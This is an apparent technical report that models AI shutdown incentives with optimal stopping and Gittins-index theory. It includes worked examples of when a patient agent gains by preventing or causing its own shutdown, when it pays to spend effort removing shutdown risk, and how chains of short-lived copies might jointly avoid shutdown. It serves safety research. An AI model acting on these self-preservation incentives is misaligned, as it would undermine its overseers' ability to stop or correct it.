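# Optimal stopping and retirement options as models of agent shutdown incentives

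## Stopping, exploring and being switched off: the basic ideas

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that studies when to end an activity whose future is uncertain. Examples include deciding when to accept an offer on a house, exercise a stock option or call off a search. Bandit problems, named after slot machines, are closely related. Their payoffs are partly unknown, and the only way to learn about an option is to try it. A similar problem arises in AI safety when people decide to switch off an agent in the middle of a task, and it matters whether the agent would do better by letting them. Optimal stopping theory gives exact conditions under which stopping is better than continuing, so it can model when an agent has an incentive to accept or resist shutdown.

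An agent collects a sure payoff of 10 when it stops. It also has an uncertain task, represented by a closed box that costs 1 to open and holds either 14 or nothing, with equal odds. These numbers come from a larger example in *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a tutorial on decisions under uncertainty. On its own, the box is worth ½ × 14 − 1 = 6, which is less than the sure payoff. But the agent can still collect the 10 after opening the box, so it loses only the fee if the box is empty. Opening the box and then taking the better payoff is worth ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 11, so the agent should open it. If the sure payoff were 13, opening the box would be worth 12.5, and the agent should stop at once.

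### The value of carrying on

The standard model of such choices is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action, which yields a reward and sets the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a small example in which the agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state. The shutdown state is absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of it. A state can also include what the agent has learned so far, which lets the model represent learning.

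Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to compare early ones with late ones. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A steady reward of 1 per step, for ever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a small change in patience can multiply what the future is worth. How far ahead rewards count is the agent's horizon. A fixed number of steps also sets a horizon, as in the box example, and then there may be no discounting at all.

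An optimal stopping problem is a decision process in which the agent can, at each step, stop and take a payoff. Retirement is the agent's own irreversible choice to do so, and the retirement payment M is the lump sum it then receives, in its own units of reward. The continuation value V is the expected total reward of carrying on now and acting optimally afterwards, with the option to stop later included. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

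V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[ max(M, V(s′)) ] }

Here s is the current state, a is any action other than stopping, r(s, a) is its immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The inner maximum represents the agent's choice, one step later, between retiring and carrying on. In the box example, this later choice accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 11.

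The agent should retire when

M ≥ V.

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) proves a rule of this form for someone who decides after each experiment whether to run another. Stated like this, the rule is close to a tautology. The hard part is finding V, because it depends on the agent's later choices, which depend on later values of V. If the number of steps is finite, one can find V by starting at the last step and working backwards.

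The optimal stopping rule can be very simple. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) studies AI models that revise their own answers, where each further round has a cost and the payoff rises in proportion to the estimated quality of the answer. The optimal policy is to stop once the estimate reaches a threshold that is the same at every stage.

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose payoffs the agent learns only by trying them. It becomes a stopping problem when one of two arms is safe, meaning that it pays a known, constant amount per step and teaches the agent nothing. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, recounts the solution that Bradt and colleagues found in 1956. The agent plays the unknown arm as long as a certain number, its index, exceeds the return of the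 safe arm, and plays the safe arm from then on. It never goes back. The safe arm brings no news, so whatever made it the better choice at one step still holds at the next. With discounting and no final step, switching to a safe arm that pays λ per step is therefore the same as retiring with M = λ/(1 − γ). (The index for this discounted case is the Gittins index, the sure payoff per step at which the agent is indifferent between the two.)

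### The shutdown problem

The worry about off switches does not require any instinct for survival. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out, an agent that maximises expected utility cannot achieve its objective, whatever the objective is, once it is dead. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, turns this into a design problem. The task is to build an agent that meets three conditions:

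- it shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- it tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the button;
- it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Without the last condition, the problem would be trivial, because an agent that does nothing meets the first two. But such an agent would be of little use, so developers might instead build agents that are competent but don't meet the first two conditions.

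Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, amends the list. His version refers to a shutdown request, which need not come through a button, and it applies only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing the request, reasoning that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Dropping the ban changes which designs count as solutions.

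### Retirement is a choice, shutdown is not

Retirement is the agent's own act, whereas shutdown is the ending of its activity by someone else or at someone else's request. The inequality M ≥ V involves only the agent, so on its own it does not describe shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish the two formally. In their model, the AI system makes an early decision, then a human instruction follows, and then the system decides whether to obey. A separate, later variable represents whether the system has in fact shut down. An agent can interfere at more than one of these points, either by disobeying the instruction or by acting beforehand so that the instruction never comes.

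Retirement is linked to shutdown by the gap V − M, where V is what the agent is left with if it stays on and M is what it is left with if it is shut down. This gap is the most the agent would give up to avoid being stopped. If the gap is negative, its size is the most the agent would give up to be stopped.

Thornley's own set-up shows how the gap becomes behaviour. The agent has three actions. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. Trying to prevent the pressing lowers the probability to f, and trying to cause it raises the probability to h. For an agent that maximises expected reward, and ignoring the cost of the attempt, leaving the button alone is worth gM + (1 − g)V and preventing is worth fM + (1 − f)V. The difference is

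(g − f)(V − M).

So the sign of the gap determines whether the agent gains by interfering, and its size determines how much reward the agent will give up to do so. If the gap is 10 and the agent can cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, it will give up as much as 4. The corresponding amount for causing the press is (h − g)(M − V). Thornley's First Theorem establishes the result about the sign without assuming that the agent maximizes expected reward. It requires only six conditions on the agent's preferences and foresight, including that its preferences are transitive and that it is indifferent to the mere act of tampering with the button.

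The formula also covers systems that pose no problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which has no knowledge of its off switch and no way to interfere with it. For MuZero, f equals g, so the gap has no effect, however large it is.

In a numerical example from Thornley, an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. It will therefore forgo the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Under ordinary discounting, any γ above about 0.495 is enough. With γ at 0.9 the agent would forgo up to about 91 facts, and with γ at 0.99 about 100. Thornley's Third Theorem shows more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown. This creates an awkward trade-off, because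 patience is also a large part of what makes an agent useful.

The gap also depends on the payoff from being stopped, as the box example shows. Suppose someone is about to stop the agent before it opens the box. If the agent keeps its sure 10, the gap is 1 and it has little reason to resist. If shutdown leaves it with nothing, the gap for the same task is 11. If the sure payoff is 13 and the agent keeps it on shutdown, the gap is −0.5. An agent that can retire will then do so. An agent that cannot retire, and must open the box unless someone stops it, would give up as much as 0.5 to get itself stopped.

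Raising M until stopping is the best choice would solve the retirement problem. But as the last case shows, it would not meet Thornley's second condition, because an agent with M above V has a reason to cause the button to be pressed. An agent that maximises expected reward is certain to meet that condition only if M equals V, and V changes every time the agent learns something.

Thornley's Second Theorem is a related result about preferences in general. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are transitive and complete (of any two prospects, it prefers one or is indifferent), it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one, so it has a reason to tamper in at least 30. In Thorstad's version of the problem, having M above V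 is less of a defect, though an agent that retires at every opportunity still fails to pursue its goals competently.

### What the translation assumes

Few papers connect optimal stopping to agent shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes close to treating shutdown as a stopping payoff. In its model, an OFF action leads from any state to an absorbing state where the reward is 0 forever. In our notation, M is 0, so the gap V − M is positive for any agent that expects positive reward from continuing. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) starts from bandit problems. It studies agents that are forced to stop when a budget runs out, and relates this to work on off switches. The full translation, in which shutdown is a retirement option and V − M is the agent's incentive to avoid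 it, is largely this report's own and is not an established result. It rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail.

The agent must maximise expected reward, or at least behave as if it did. Thornley's theorems make weaker assumptions, but the second and third still require complete preferences. If an agent has no preference between stopping now and carrying on, but is not indifferent between them either, V − M is undefined for it.

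A formal model must also assign a definite value to being off, and the agent's behavior depends a good deal on that value. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose reward is 0 in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else, so it goes to the shutdown state of its own accord.

The value of being off can also affect an agent's conduct long before anyone stops it. For instance, an agent has more reason to gamble if being stopped cancels its losses. In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an AI assistant has a user whose remaining goodwill stands at 10, and the conversation ends if it reaches zero. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7 and an extreme answer 4.5, because the extreme one carries a 5% risk of losing 100. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 it has left, which raises the expected rewards to 8 for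 the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one. With one round to go, the assistant therefore picks the extreme answer.

Finally, stopping has to be irreversible. Suppose people switch the agent off for ten steps and are certain to restart it in the same state. With γ at 0.99 and no reward in the meantime, being off is worth about 0.9 V, so the gap shrinks to roughly a tenth of V. A patient agent therefore loses much less from a pause it expects to end than from a shutdown.

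Another difficulty is which V to use. Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that should raise the agent's estimate of the chance that carrying on will end badly, so the relevant V is the one the agent holds after hearing the request, which may be well below the earlier one. This is a good objection for an agent whose reward falls when things go badly for people. But if the agent's reward does not depend on how people fare, a request made for their sake need not lower V, so the gap can stay the same. Thorstad replies that those who expect such indifference have yet to argue for it.

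## One uncertain task and a payment for retiring

In the box example, the break-even sure payoff is 12, because the expected gain from opening the box is then ½ × (14 − 12) = 1, which equals the fee. Scully and Terenin use this number as the box's index and describe the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one. For a task with many steps, the equivalent sure option is a payment for retiring, and its size depends on what the agent might still learn and how far ahead it looks.

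### The price of willing retirement

The mathematician Peter Whittle put the problem in the following form. An agent has one uncertain task and a standing offer to retire, at any step, for a lump sum M. Dhankhar, Mishra and Bodas (2024), in *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index*, give the equation for the value of this position, which in our notation is

V(x, M) = max{ M, r(x) + γ E[V(x′, M)] }

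Here x is the state of the task, r(x) is the expected reward from one more try, and x′ is the state after that try. The second term in the braces is the continuation value from the previous section. V(x, M) is the value of being able to either try again or retire for M, so it is never less than M.

If M is small, the agent prefers to go on, and V(x, M) is above M. The indifference payment M(x) is the smallest M at which the two are equal. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins Index Is Optimal for Dynamic Allocation with Conditionally Independent Filtrations*, calls it "the equitable surrender value", the least that the agent must receive to quit now. As a sure income per step, the same price is

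G(x) = (1 − γ) M(x),

which is the Gittins index. An agent with a standing offer of M retires the first time that M(x) falls to M or below.

There is an equivalent definition that makes some indices easy to calculate. According to Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, the index is the highest value that any stopping rule can give to the ratio

expected discounted reward before stopping ÷ expected discounted time before stopping.

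Discounted time counts 1 for the first step, γ for the second, γ² for the third and so on. The agent must try the task once, and can then decide when to stop based on the evidence so far. If it always stops after one try, the ratio is r(x), the expected immediate payoff, so the index is at least r(x). The index is higher whenever the agent can gain by continuing after good news and stopping after bad news.

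*Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) includes a numerical example that illustrates the ratio. With γ at 0.75, one state of a task gives a reward of 16 and leads with probability 0.8 to a state that gives 30. An agent that continues only if it reaches the better state expects 16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30 = 34 in discounted reward, over 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6 units of discounted time. That is 21.25 per unit, well above the immediate reward of 16. The excess comes entirely from the prospect of a better state, as it might for an agent halfway through a project whose rewards come late. It isn't an exploration premium, because the agent learns nothing here. Another state in the same example gives a reward of only 4 but has an index of 13.2.

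Weber also interprets the index as a fair charge, the most a gambler would pay per step for the right to continue the task and stop at will. This suggests that a designer could get the same behaviour by charging the agent λ for each step it runs and giving it nothing when it retires, instead of giving it λ per step in retirement. That change lowers V and M by the same amount, so V − M stays the same.

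### A task with an unknown success rate

A task pays 1 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. Its success probability is fixed but unknown, and the agent initially regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is ½ at the start, ⅔ after one success and ⅓ after one failure. The agent can instead choose a safe arm that pays λ per step. For now there is a deadline and no discounting.

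With one step left, the agent has no use for information, and the break-even λ is ½.

With two steps left, the agent can try the task, carry on if it succeeds and take the safe payoff if it fails. That is worth

½ + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × λ = 5/6 + λ/2.

Two steps on the safe arm are worth 2λ. The two are equal when λ = 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three steps left, a failure at the first try sends the agent to the safe arm for the other two steps, which gives it 2λ. (A second try would be worthwhile only if λ were below 3/8.) After a success it tries again. A second success raises the chance of a third to ¾. A failure at that point lowers the chance to ½, and the agent takes λ for the last step. So after a first success, the remaining two steps are worth ⅔ + ⅔ × ¾ + ⅓ × λ = 7/6 + λ/3. The whole plan is worth

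½ + ½ × (7/6 + λ/3) + ½ × 2λ = 13/12 + 7λ/6.

Setting this equal to 3λ gives λ = 13/22, or about 0.591. The same method gives λ = 77/125, or 0.616, for four steps. The expected payoff of the next try is always ½, so the exploration premium is the amount by which λ exceeds ½.

In this version, retirement is worth less the longer the agent waits, because fewer steps of safe income remain. A retirement payment has an effect only if the agent loses something by waiting. If the agent could collect the same lump sum at any time up to the deadline, it would never retire early, since it could do all the work first and collect afterwards.

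With discounting and no deadline, delay does cost something. Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, writes the corresponding equation, with m for the current chance of success:

V = max{ λ/(1 − γ), m + γ [ m V(after a success) + (1 − m) V(after a failure) ] }

There is no last step to work back from, so the indices must be approximated numerically. Chakravorty and Mahajan explain that John Gittins did this by cutting off the calculation after a large number of tries. Weber's table counts from one success and one failure, so its entry for 1 and 1 is the untried task, which has an index of 0.7029 at γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.75, the glossary entry *Gittens Index* (2019) quotes 0.6211 from Gittins's 1979 paper. For γ = 0.99, the usual figure is about 0.87.

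Two short calculations can check these figures. Quitting at the first failure is one possible stopping rule, so its ratio is a lower limit for the index. Under the uniform prior, the chance of starting with k successes in a row is 1/(k + 1), and the ratio for this rule is 0.68 at γ = 0.9 and 0.79 at γ = 0.99. The upper limit comes from assuming that a single try reveals the success probability exactly, which can only make trying more attractive. The break-even payoff would then be 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is 0.76 at γ = 0.9 and 0.91 at γ = 0.99. Both 0.703 and 0.87 fall within their limits.

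| Horizon | Break-even payoff per step | Exploration premium | Equivalent lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 0.556 | 0.056 | 1.1 |
| 3 steps | 0.591 | 0.091 | 1.8 |
| 4 steps | 0.616 | 0.116 | 2.5 |
| γ = 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.121 | 2.5 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.203 | 7.0 |
| γ = 0.99 | about 0.87 | about 0.37 | about 87 |

### What the agent asks for as it learns

At γ = 0.9, the lowest payment for which an agent that has not yet tried the task will retire is 7.0. This price is 8.0 after one success and 5.0 after one failure. If the standing offer is 6, the agent tries the task and retires if the first try fails. If the first try succeeds and the second fails, its price is 6.3, so it continues. No fixed payment keeps the agent indifferent for long, so some proposals, discussed in a later section, make compensation vary with V.

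The premium shrinks with experience. An agent that has seen as many successes as failures expects ½ from the next try, but in Weber's table its index falls from 0.703 for the untried task to 0.635 after one of each and 0.545 after seven of each. Chakravorty and Mahajan report a proof by Frank Kelly that the index approaches the true success probability as tries accumulate, though more slowly when γ is close to 1. If two agents expect the same from the next try, the one that knows its task well should therefore accept a smaller payment to retire than the one that has just started.

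Ignorance can even outweigh a worse record. Weber compares two drugs. On the table's way of counting, one has had 1 success and 2 failures, and the other 5 successes and 6 failures. Their expected success rates are 0.40 and 0.46, but their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the next patient should get the drug with the worse expected rate. (Weber's slides give the rates as 0.43 and 0.47, because they count the same entries differently. The order is the same.)

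An agent that has retired may also have left a good task. When the payment for retiring is 6, the agent above quits after a single failure, which happens one time in ten even if the task succeeds 90% of the time. Quitting is not a mistake given what the agent knew, but it means that willing retirement is weak evidence that the work was not worth doing.

The agent requires a larger payment to retire when the offer stays open. At γ = 0.9, an agent that has not yet tried the task loses ½ per step if it is switched off with no payment, a discounted total of 5. If the offer were open only now, a payment of 5 would be enough. When the offer stays open, the agent requires 7.0, because it can try the task and still take the payment if the first tries go badly. At γ = 0.99, the two amounts are 50 and about 87.

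Wang shows more generally that raising the payment M by one unit raises V(x, M) by the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until the agent retires. Each unit added to the payment therefore narrows the gap V − M by less than one unit.

These papers on bandits do not discuss shutdown, but the comparison suggests that an agent would stop willingly for a smaller payment if the offer lapses. The agent has to believe the offer will lapse, however. And if it turns the offer down, it is left with the full gap, because it gets nothing when someone stops it.

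Another possibility is to give the agent new work instead of a payment. Chakravorty and Mahajan recount Michael Katehakis and Arthur Veinott's result that M(x) equals the value of being in state x with the option to return to it at any time. Always being ready to move the agent to a fresh task of the same kind, with no time lost, is therefore equivalent to offering it 7.0 at γ = 0.9. The agent would gladly move after a first failure but would rather stay after a first success, when its price is 8.0.

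Calculating these payments requires knowing the odds. Dhankhar and colleagues give a method for learning the payments by trial and error instead. For every state, it keeps an estimate of M(x) and an estimate of what going on is worth when that payment is on offer. After each try, it moves the estimated payment slightly towards the estimated value of going on, and it updates the values faster than the payments. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct indices. A designer could in principle use this method to find out what payment an agent would accept, but it needs many visits to each state, and an agent in a new situation has not yet made any.

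### Patience and deadlines

Chakravorty and Mahajan also report Kelly's result that the index never falls as the discount factor rises. This is because the agent gives up the safe payoff immediately when it tries the task, but benefits from what it learns for as long as it can use the information. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, notes that the horizon or the discount factor implicitly sets the relative weights of learning and earning. Goodman's rule of thumb for comparing horizons and discount factors is that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to planning for T periods. It works well here, since four steps give an index of 0.616 and γ = 0.75 gives 0.621.

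By this rule, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 is like going from 10 periods to 100. The lump sum then rises about twelvefold, from 7 to 87. A factor of 10 comes from the income lasting longer, and the rest comes from the higher exploration premium.

An approaching deadline can change whether the agent minds being stopped, even when it learns nothing new. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.57 per step. With three steps left, an agent that has not yet tried the task should try it, because 0.57 is below the break-even payment of 0.591. With two steps left, it should take the safe arm, because the break-even payment has fallen to 0.556. If the safe arm stands for what the agent receives when someone stops it, the same agent would mind being stopped with three steps left and welcome it with two.

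### When someone else may end the task

So far the agent has decided when to stop. Now suppose that after each step someone outside shuts it down with probability p, after which it gets neither task rewards nor the safe income. A reward one step ahead reaches the agent only if it is still running, so the agent discounts that reward by γ(1 − p) instead of γ. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. The encyclopedia entry *Gittins index* defines the discount factor as the probability that the process does not terminate.

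An agent with γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1/11 per step behaves like one with γ = 0.9 and no risk, because 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9. The risk lowers its index for the untried task from about 0.87 to 0.70, and the smallest lump sum it would accept to retire from about 87 to 7.

The payment the agent requires to retire depends on what a shutdown would take away. If no later shutdown could touch a retired agent's income, it would accept 0.07 per step, since 0.07/(1 − 0.99) is also 7. If an outside shutdown paid the same lump sum as retirement, the agent would require 70, because it would no longer risk losing the payment by waiting.

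A risk of shutdown thus makes willing retirement cheap. It also gives the agent a reason to get rid of the risk. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns a steady r per step and faces a constant probability p of shutdown. Its expected total is

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

and if it could remove the risk at no cost this would rise to r/(1 − γ). The gain is

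r γ p / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p)) ].

With γ at 0.99, the agent's expected return is 100r without the risk, about 50r with a 1% risk per step, and 10r with a risk of 1/11 per step.

These two effects of p interact. Consider an agent with γ = 0.99, an untried task, a shutdown risk of 1/11 and a standing offer of 10 to retire. If it can do nothing about the risk, the lowest payment it would accept is 7, so it retires. If it can spend one step to remove the risk permanently, it expects about 50 from the task, minus the cost of the attempt. It will then refuse the 10 and make the attempt if the attempt costs less than about 39. So a payment that seems generous may be enough only for agents that cannot interfere with shutdown.

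Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. The gain would be smaller if the attempt could fail, or if the people in charge responded by raising p.

### Short horizons as a design choice

Since patience drives up both the price of retirement and the gain from avoiding shutdown, an obvious design change is to build agents that don't look far ahead. In Saklakov's model, removing the risk takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. Setting all other costs to zero and simplifying the formulas, the attempt is worthwhile only if

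γ > 1/(1 + √p).

For a 1% risk, the threshold for γ is 0.909. An agent with γ = 0.9 expects 9r if it spends a step removing the risk and about 9.2r if it keeps working, so it keeps working. An agent with γ = 0.99 gains nearly 49r by removing the risk. The shorter horizon removes the motive to interfere, even without a rule against it.

A shorter horizon deters interference only because the agent loses a step of work by interfering. If the agent could avoid shutdown without any loss, it would gain by doing so at any γ above zero. A shorter horizon reduces what the agent will give up to avoid shutdown, but doesn't change the sign of the gap. It also gives less protection as p rises. With a risk of 1/11, the threshold is about 0.77, so the agent with γ at 0.9 would interfere.

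Making an agent impatient reduces the useful work it does. With γ at 0.9, an agent prefers 1 unit of reward now to 100 units in 50 steps, which it values at about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, it values them at about 60. The impatient agent also learns less. If the safe arm gives a reward of 0.75 per step, the patient agent tries the uncertain task but the impatient one never does, even though a quarter of such tasks have a success rate above 0.75.

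A deadline sacrifices less than discounting does, because an agent with 100 steps left and no discounting still gives full weight to a reward 50 steps away. At the start, this agent has about as much to lose from shutdown as one with γ at 0.99, but the amount shrinks as the deadline approaches. A deadline seems the better choice for work that comes in separate pieces, though it gives little protection in the early steps.

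For some years, people on AI safety forums have argued about limited horizons. A typical proposal is an agent that earns as much money as it can for one day and then switches itself off. Critics reply that such an agent changes goals at the end of the day, and that an agent rewarded for being off might go to great lengths to stop anyone from turning it on again. Giving no reward for staying off removes that incentive. A very capable agent could still do serious harm within a day, whatever the discount factor.

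The developer might also run a new copy of the agent every day. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers agents at successive time steps that can each press a button, where each is 9 units better off if none of them presses it. An agent that cares only about its own step might still not press, reasoning that its predecessors think as it does and will have made the same choice. If so, a chain of short-lived agents could act like one agent with a long horizon and avoid shutdown for the sake of its later members. But an agent could instead look at what its predecessor did, take the benefit and press the button anyway, because its choice can't change the past. Which of these happens depends on how the agents reason about copies of themselves, which a discount factor does not determine.

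Others doubt that developers can tell what horizon a trained system has. A language model is trained to predict the next word, but the people who wrote the text were planning ahead, and predicting their words well may require some planning too.

People could rate each action for its long-run promise, so that the agent needs to care only about the next rating. This may recover part of the lost work while keeping the agent's own horizon short. The foresight then has to come from the raters, which limits how useful the agent can be in areas where people can't judge which actions will lead to good results later.

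### Bonuses for exploring

Many learning agents do not solve Whittle's equation, and designers often get them to explore by adding a bonus, extra reward for trying things the agent knows little about. In Weber's ratio, a constant bonus of b per try adds b times the discounted time to the numerator, so it raises the index by exactly b. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 raises the index of the untried task from 0.70 to 0.80 and the payment needed for the agent to retire from 7 to 8. Bonuses usually shrink as tries accumulate, in which case the index rises by less than the initial bonus.

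An agent that already plans for what it will learn would count the value of information twice if it also received an exploration bonus. It would then demand a larger payment to retire than the task is worth, even by its own estimate of the task's rewards. If designers want such an agent to stop readily, they could remove the bonus after training, or at least stop giving it after a shutdown request. This, too, is an inference from the bandit model, and it assumes that the agent acts on the reward it currently receives and has not learned to value exploring for its own sake.

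Upper-confidence rules have a similar effect. An agent that follows one rates each option by the highest payoff that is still plausible given the evidence, and picks the option with the highest rating. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for tasks with normally distributed payoffs, a very patient agent's Gittins index is almost the same thing. If the agent's estimate of the average payoff has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the index approaches

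μ + σ Φ⁻¹(γ)

as γ approaches 1, where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability γ. The multiplier of σ is 1.28 for γ = 0.9 and 2.33 for γ = 0.99.

The match holds only in the limit. For the success-or-failure task, which the theorem does not cover, the same method would give ratings of 0.9 and 0.99, while the true indices are 0.70 and 0.87. An agent that used it at γ = 0.9 would refuse a lump sum of 8, although the best policy is to accept anything above 7.03. According to the note, upper-confidence rules can explore wastefully when payoffs are noisy and the horizon is short.

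*On Bayesian Index Policies* uses finite-horizon Gittins indices to work out how much upper-confidence rules should explore. In its worked example, the indices fall from 0.616 with four steps left to 0.5 with one, so an agent that followed them would accept a sure payoff more readily as its deadline approached.

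## Several tasks and one retirement payment

An agent that gives up on one task may have others to turn to, but retiring means giving up all of them at once. Computing the agent's best plan directly is rarely feasible, because ten tasks with a hundred possible states each give 10²⁰ combined states. John Gittins solved this problem, known as the multi-armed bandit problem, in the 1970s by showing that the agent can value each task separately.

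At each step the agent either works on one task or retires for a lump sum M. The tasks are independent, and a task changes only while the agent works on it. The horizon is infinite and the discounting exponential, conditions that *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* also attaches to the result. Under these assumptions, the index theorem gives the best policy:

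- while working, always choose the task with the highest Gittins index;
- retire as soon as M is at least as large as the indifference payment of every task.

The retirement rule follows from the rule for choosing among tasks, because retiring is equivalent to switching to a safe arm whose index is always (1 − γ)M.

Weber applies the theorem to jobs that take a known number of steps and pay only on completion. If a job pays r after t more steps, an agent that finishes it and then retires gets γᵗ(r + M). Setting this equal to M gives an indifference payment of rγᵗ/(1 − γᵗ). Suppose γ = 0.9, job A pays 5 after two steps, and job B pays 12 after five. B is worth more on its own (7.1 against 4.1), but A has the higher indifference payment (21.3 against 17.3), so the agent should do A first. That order is worth 9.8, and the reverse order is worth 9.5. With a standing retirement offer of 20, the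 agent finishes A and then retires without starting B.

The payment needed to retire the agent also rises as a job nears completion. One step before the end of B, the agent would need 108 to retire immediately, because waiting one more step reduces the value of the payment by only a tenth and earns the agent the reward of 12. If the offer were about to expire, 10.8 would be enough. This suggests that an agent would accept a much smaller payment to retire between jobs than just before finishing one, although Weber's subject is scheduling, not shutdown.

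### Two boxes and a fallback

The full version of the box example from the beginning adds a second box. Box 1 is the original, which holds 14 with probability ½. Box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. Each costs 1 to open. The agent can open the boxes in any order and finally keeps either one prize or the same fallback of 10 as before. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed problems of this kind in 1979 under the name Pandora's box. The example has no discounting, but the version of the index theorem that Scully and Terenin prove also covers this case.

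An agent that looks only one step ahead compares what each box would add if it had to stop afterwards. Opening box 1 and stopping is worth 11. Opening box 2 and stopping is worth 1/5 × 18 + 4/5 × 10 − 1 = 10.6. So it opens box 1. If it finds 14, it stops, and if the box is empty, it goes on to box 2. The whole plan is worth

½ × 14 + ½ × 10.6 − 1 = 11.3.

Starting with box 2, and opening box 1 only if box 2 is empty, is worth

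1/5 × 18 + 4/5 × 11 − 1 = 11.4.

The order makes no difference if both boxes are empty. If only box 1 is full, which happens 40% of the time, starting with box 2 wastes a fee of 1. If only box 2 is full (10%), starting with it saves a fee. If both are full (also 10%), an agent that starts with box 1 takes the 14 and never finds the 18, so it gets 4 less than if it had started with box 2. On average, starting with box 2 gains 0.1. An agent that looks only one step ahead misses this because it ignores what it will do after an empty box. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases it can be arbitrarily large.

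Box 1 has an index of 12, as before. For box 2, the expected gain over a fallback of α is 1/5 × (18 − α), which equals the fee when α is 13, so its index is 13. Because box 2 has the higher index, the agent should open it first, unless the fallback is above 13, in which case it should retire at once.

| Fallback (M) | Best plan | Value of carrying on (V) | Gap (V − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open box 2, then box 1 if it is empty | 7.4 | 7.4 |
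| 10 | The same, taking the fallback if both are empty | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 12.5 | Open box 2, then retire if it is empty | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| 14 | Retire at once | 13.8 | −0.2 |

With a fallback of 12.5, the agent tries box 2 instead of retiring immediately, even though the fallback is far above what either box is worth on its own (6 and 2.6). If box 2 fails, the agent takes the fallback rather than trying box 1.

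The example also shows why the theorem needs an unlimited horizon. If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be the right choice, by 11 to 10.6. The deadline changes the order of work, though here the agent still retires only when the fallback reaches 13.

### Whittle's proof

Whittle's proof starts from the single-task result that each unit added to the payment raises the agent's value by the expected value of γ^τ. For task i, this factor is Dᵢ(m), the expected value of γ^τᵢ, where τᵢ is the number of steps the agent would work on task i alone before retiring for m. Dᵢ(m) lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 once m is high enough for the agent to retire immediately.

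Now suppose the agent has n tasks and follows the index rule. It retires only when every task has fallen to an indifference payment of m or less. Each task changes only while the agent works on it, so the agent spends the same number of steps on task i as it would if it had no other task. The total delay is τ₁ + … + τₙ, and because the tasks are independent, the expected discount over the whole delay is the product of the separate factors. That product is the rate at which the agent's value Φ rises with the payment. At some very high payment K, the agent retires immediately whatever happens, so Φ(K) = K. Adding up the changes from K down to M gives Whittle's formula:

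Φ(M) = K − ∫ D₁(m) D₂(m) … Dₙ(m) dm, with m running from M to K.

We can check the formula with the boxes. Without discounting, each factor is the chance that the agent ends up taking the fallback. Between 10 and 12, the factors are ½ and 4/5, and the product is 0.4. Between 12 and 13, the agent no longer opens box 1, so the product is 4/5. With K = 13, the formula gives 13 − 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.8 = 11.4, which matches the earlier result.

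It remains to show that no other policy does better. Wang sets out the argument in detail. Choose any task i, and let P(m) be the product of all the other tasks' factors. P rises with m until it reaches 1. Integrating by parts turns the formula into

Φ(M) = P(M) Vᵢ(M) + ∫ Vᵢ(m) dP(m),

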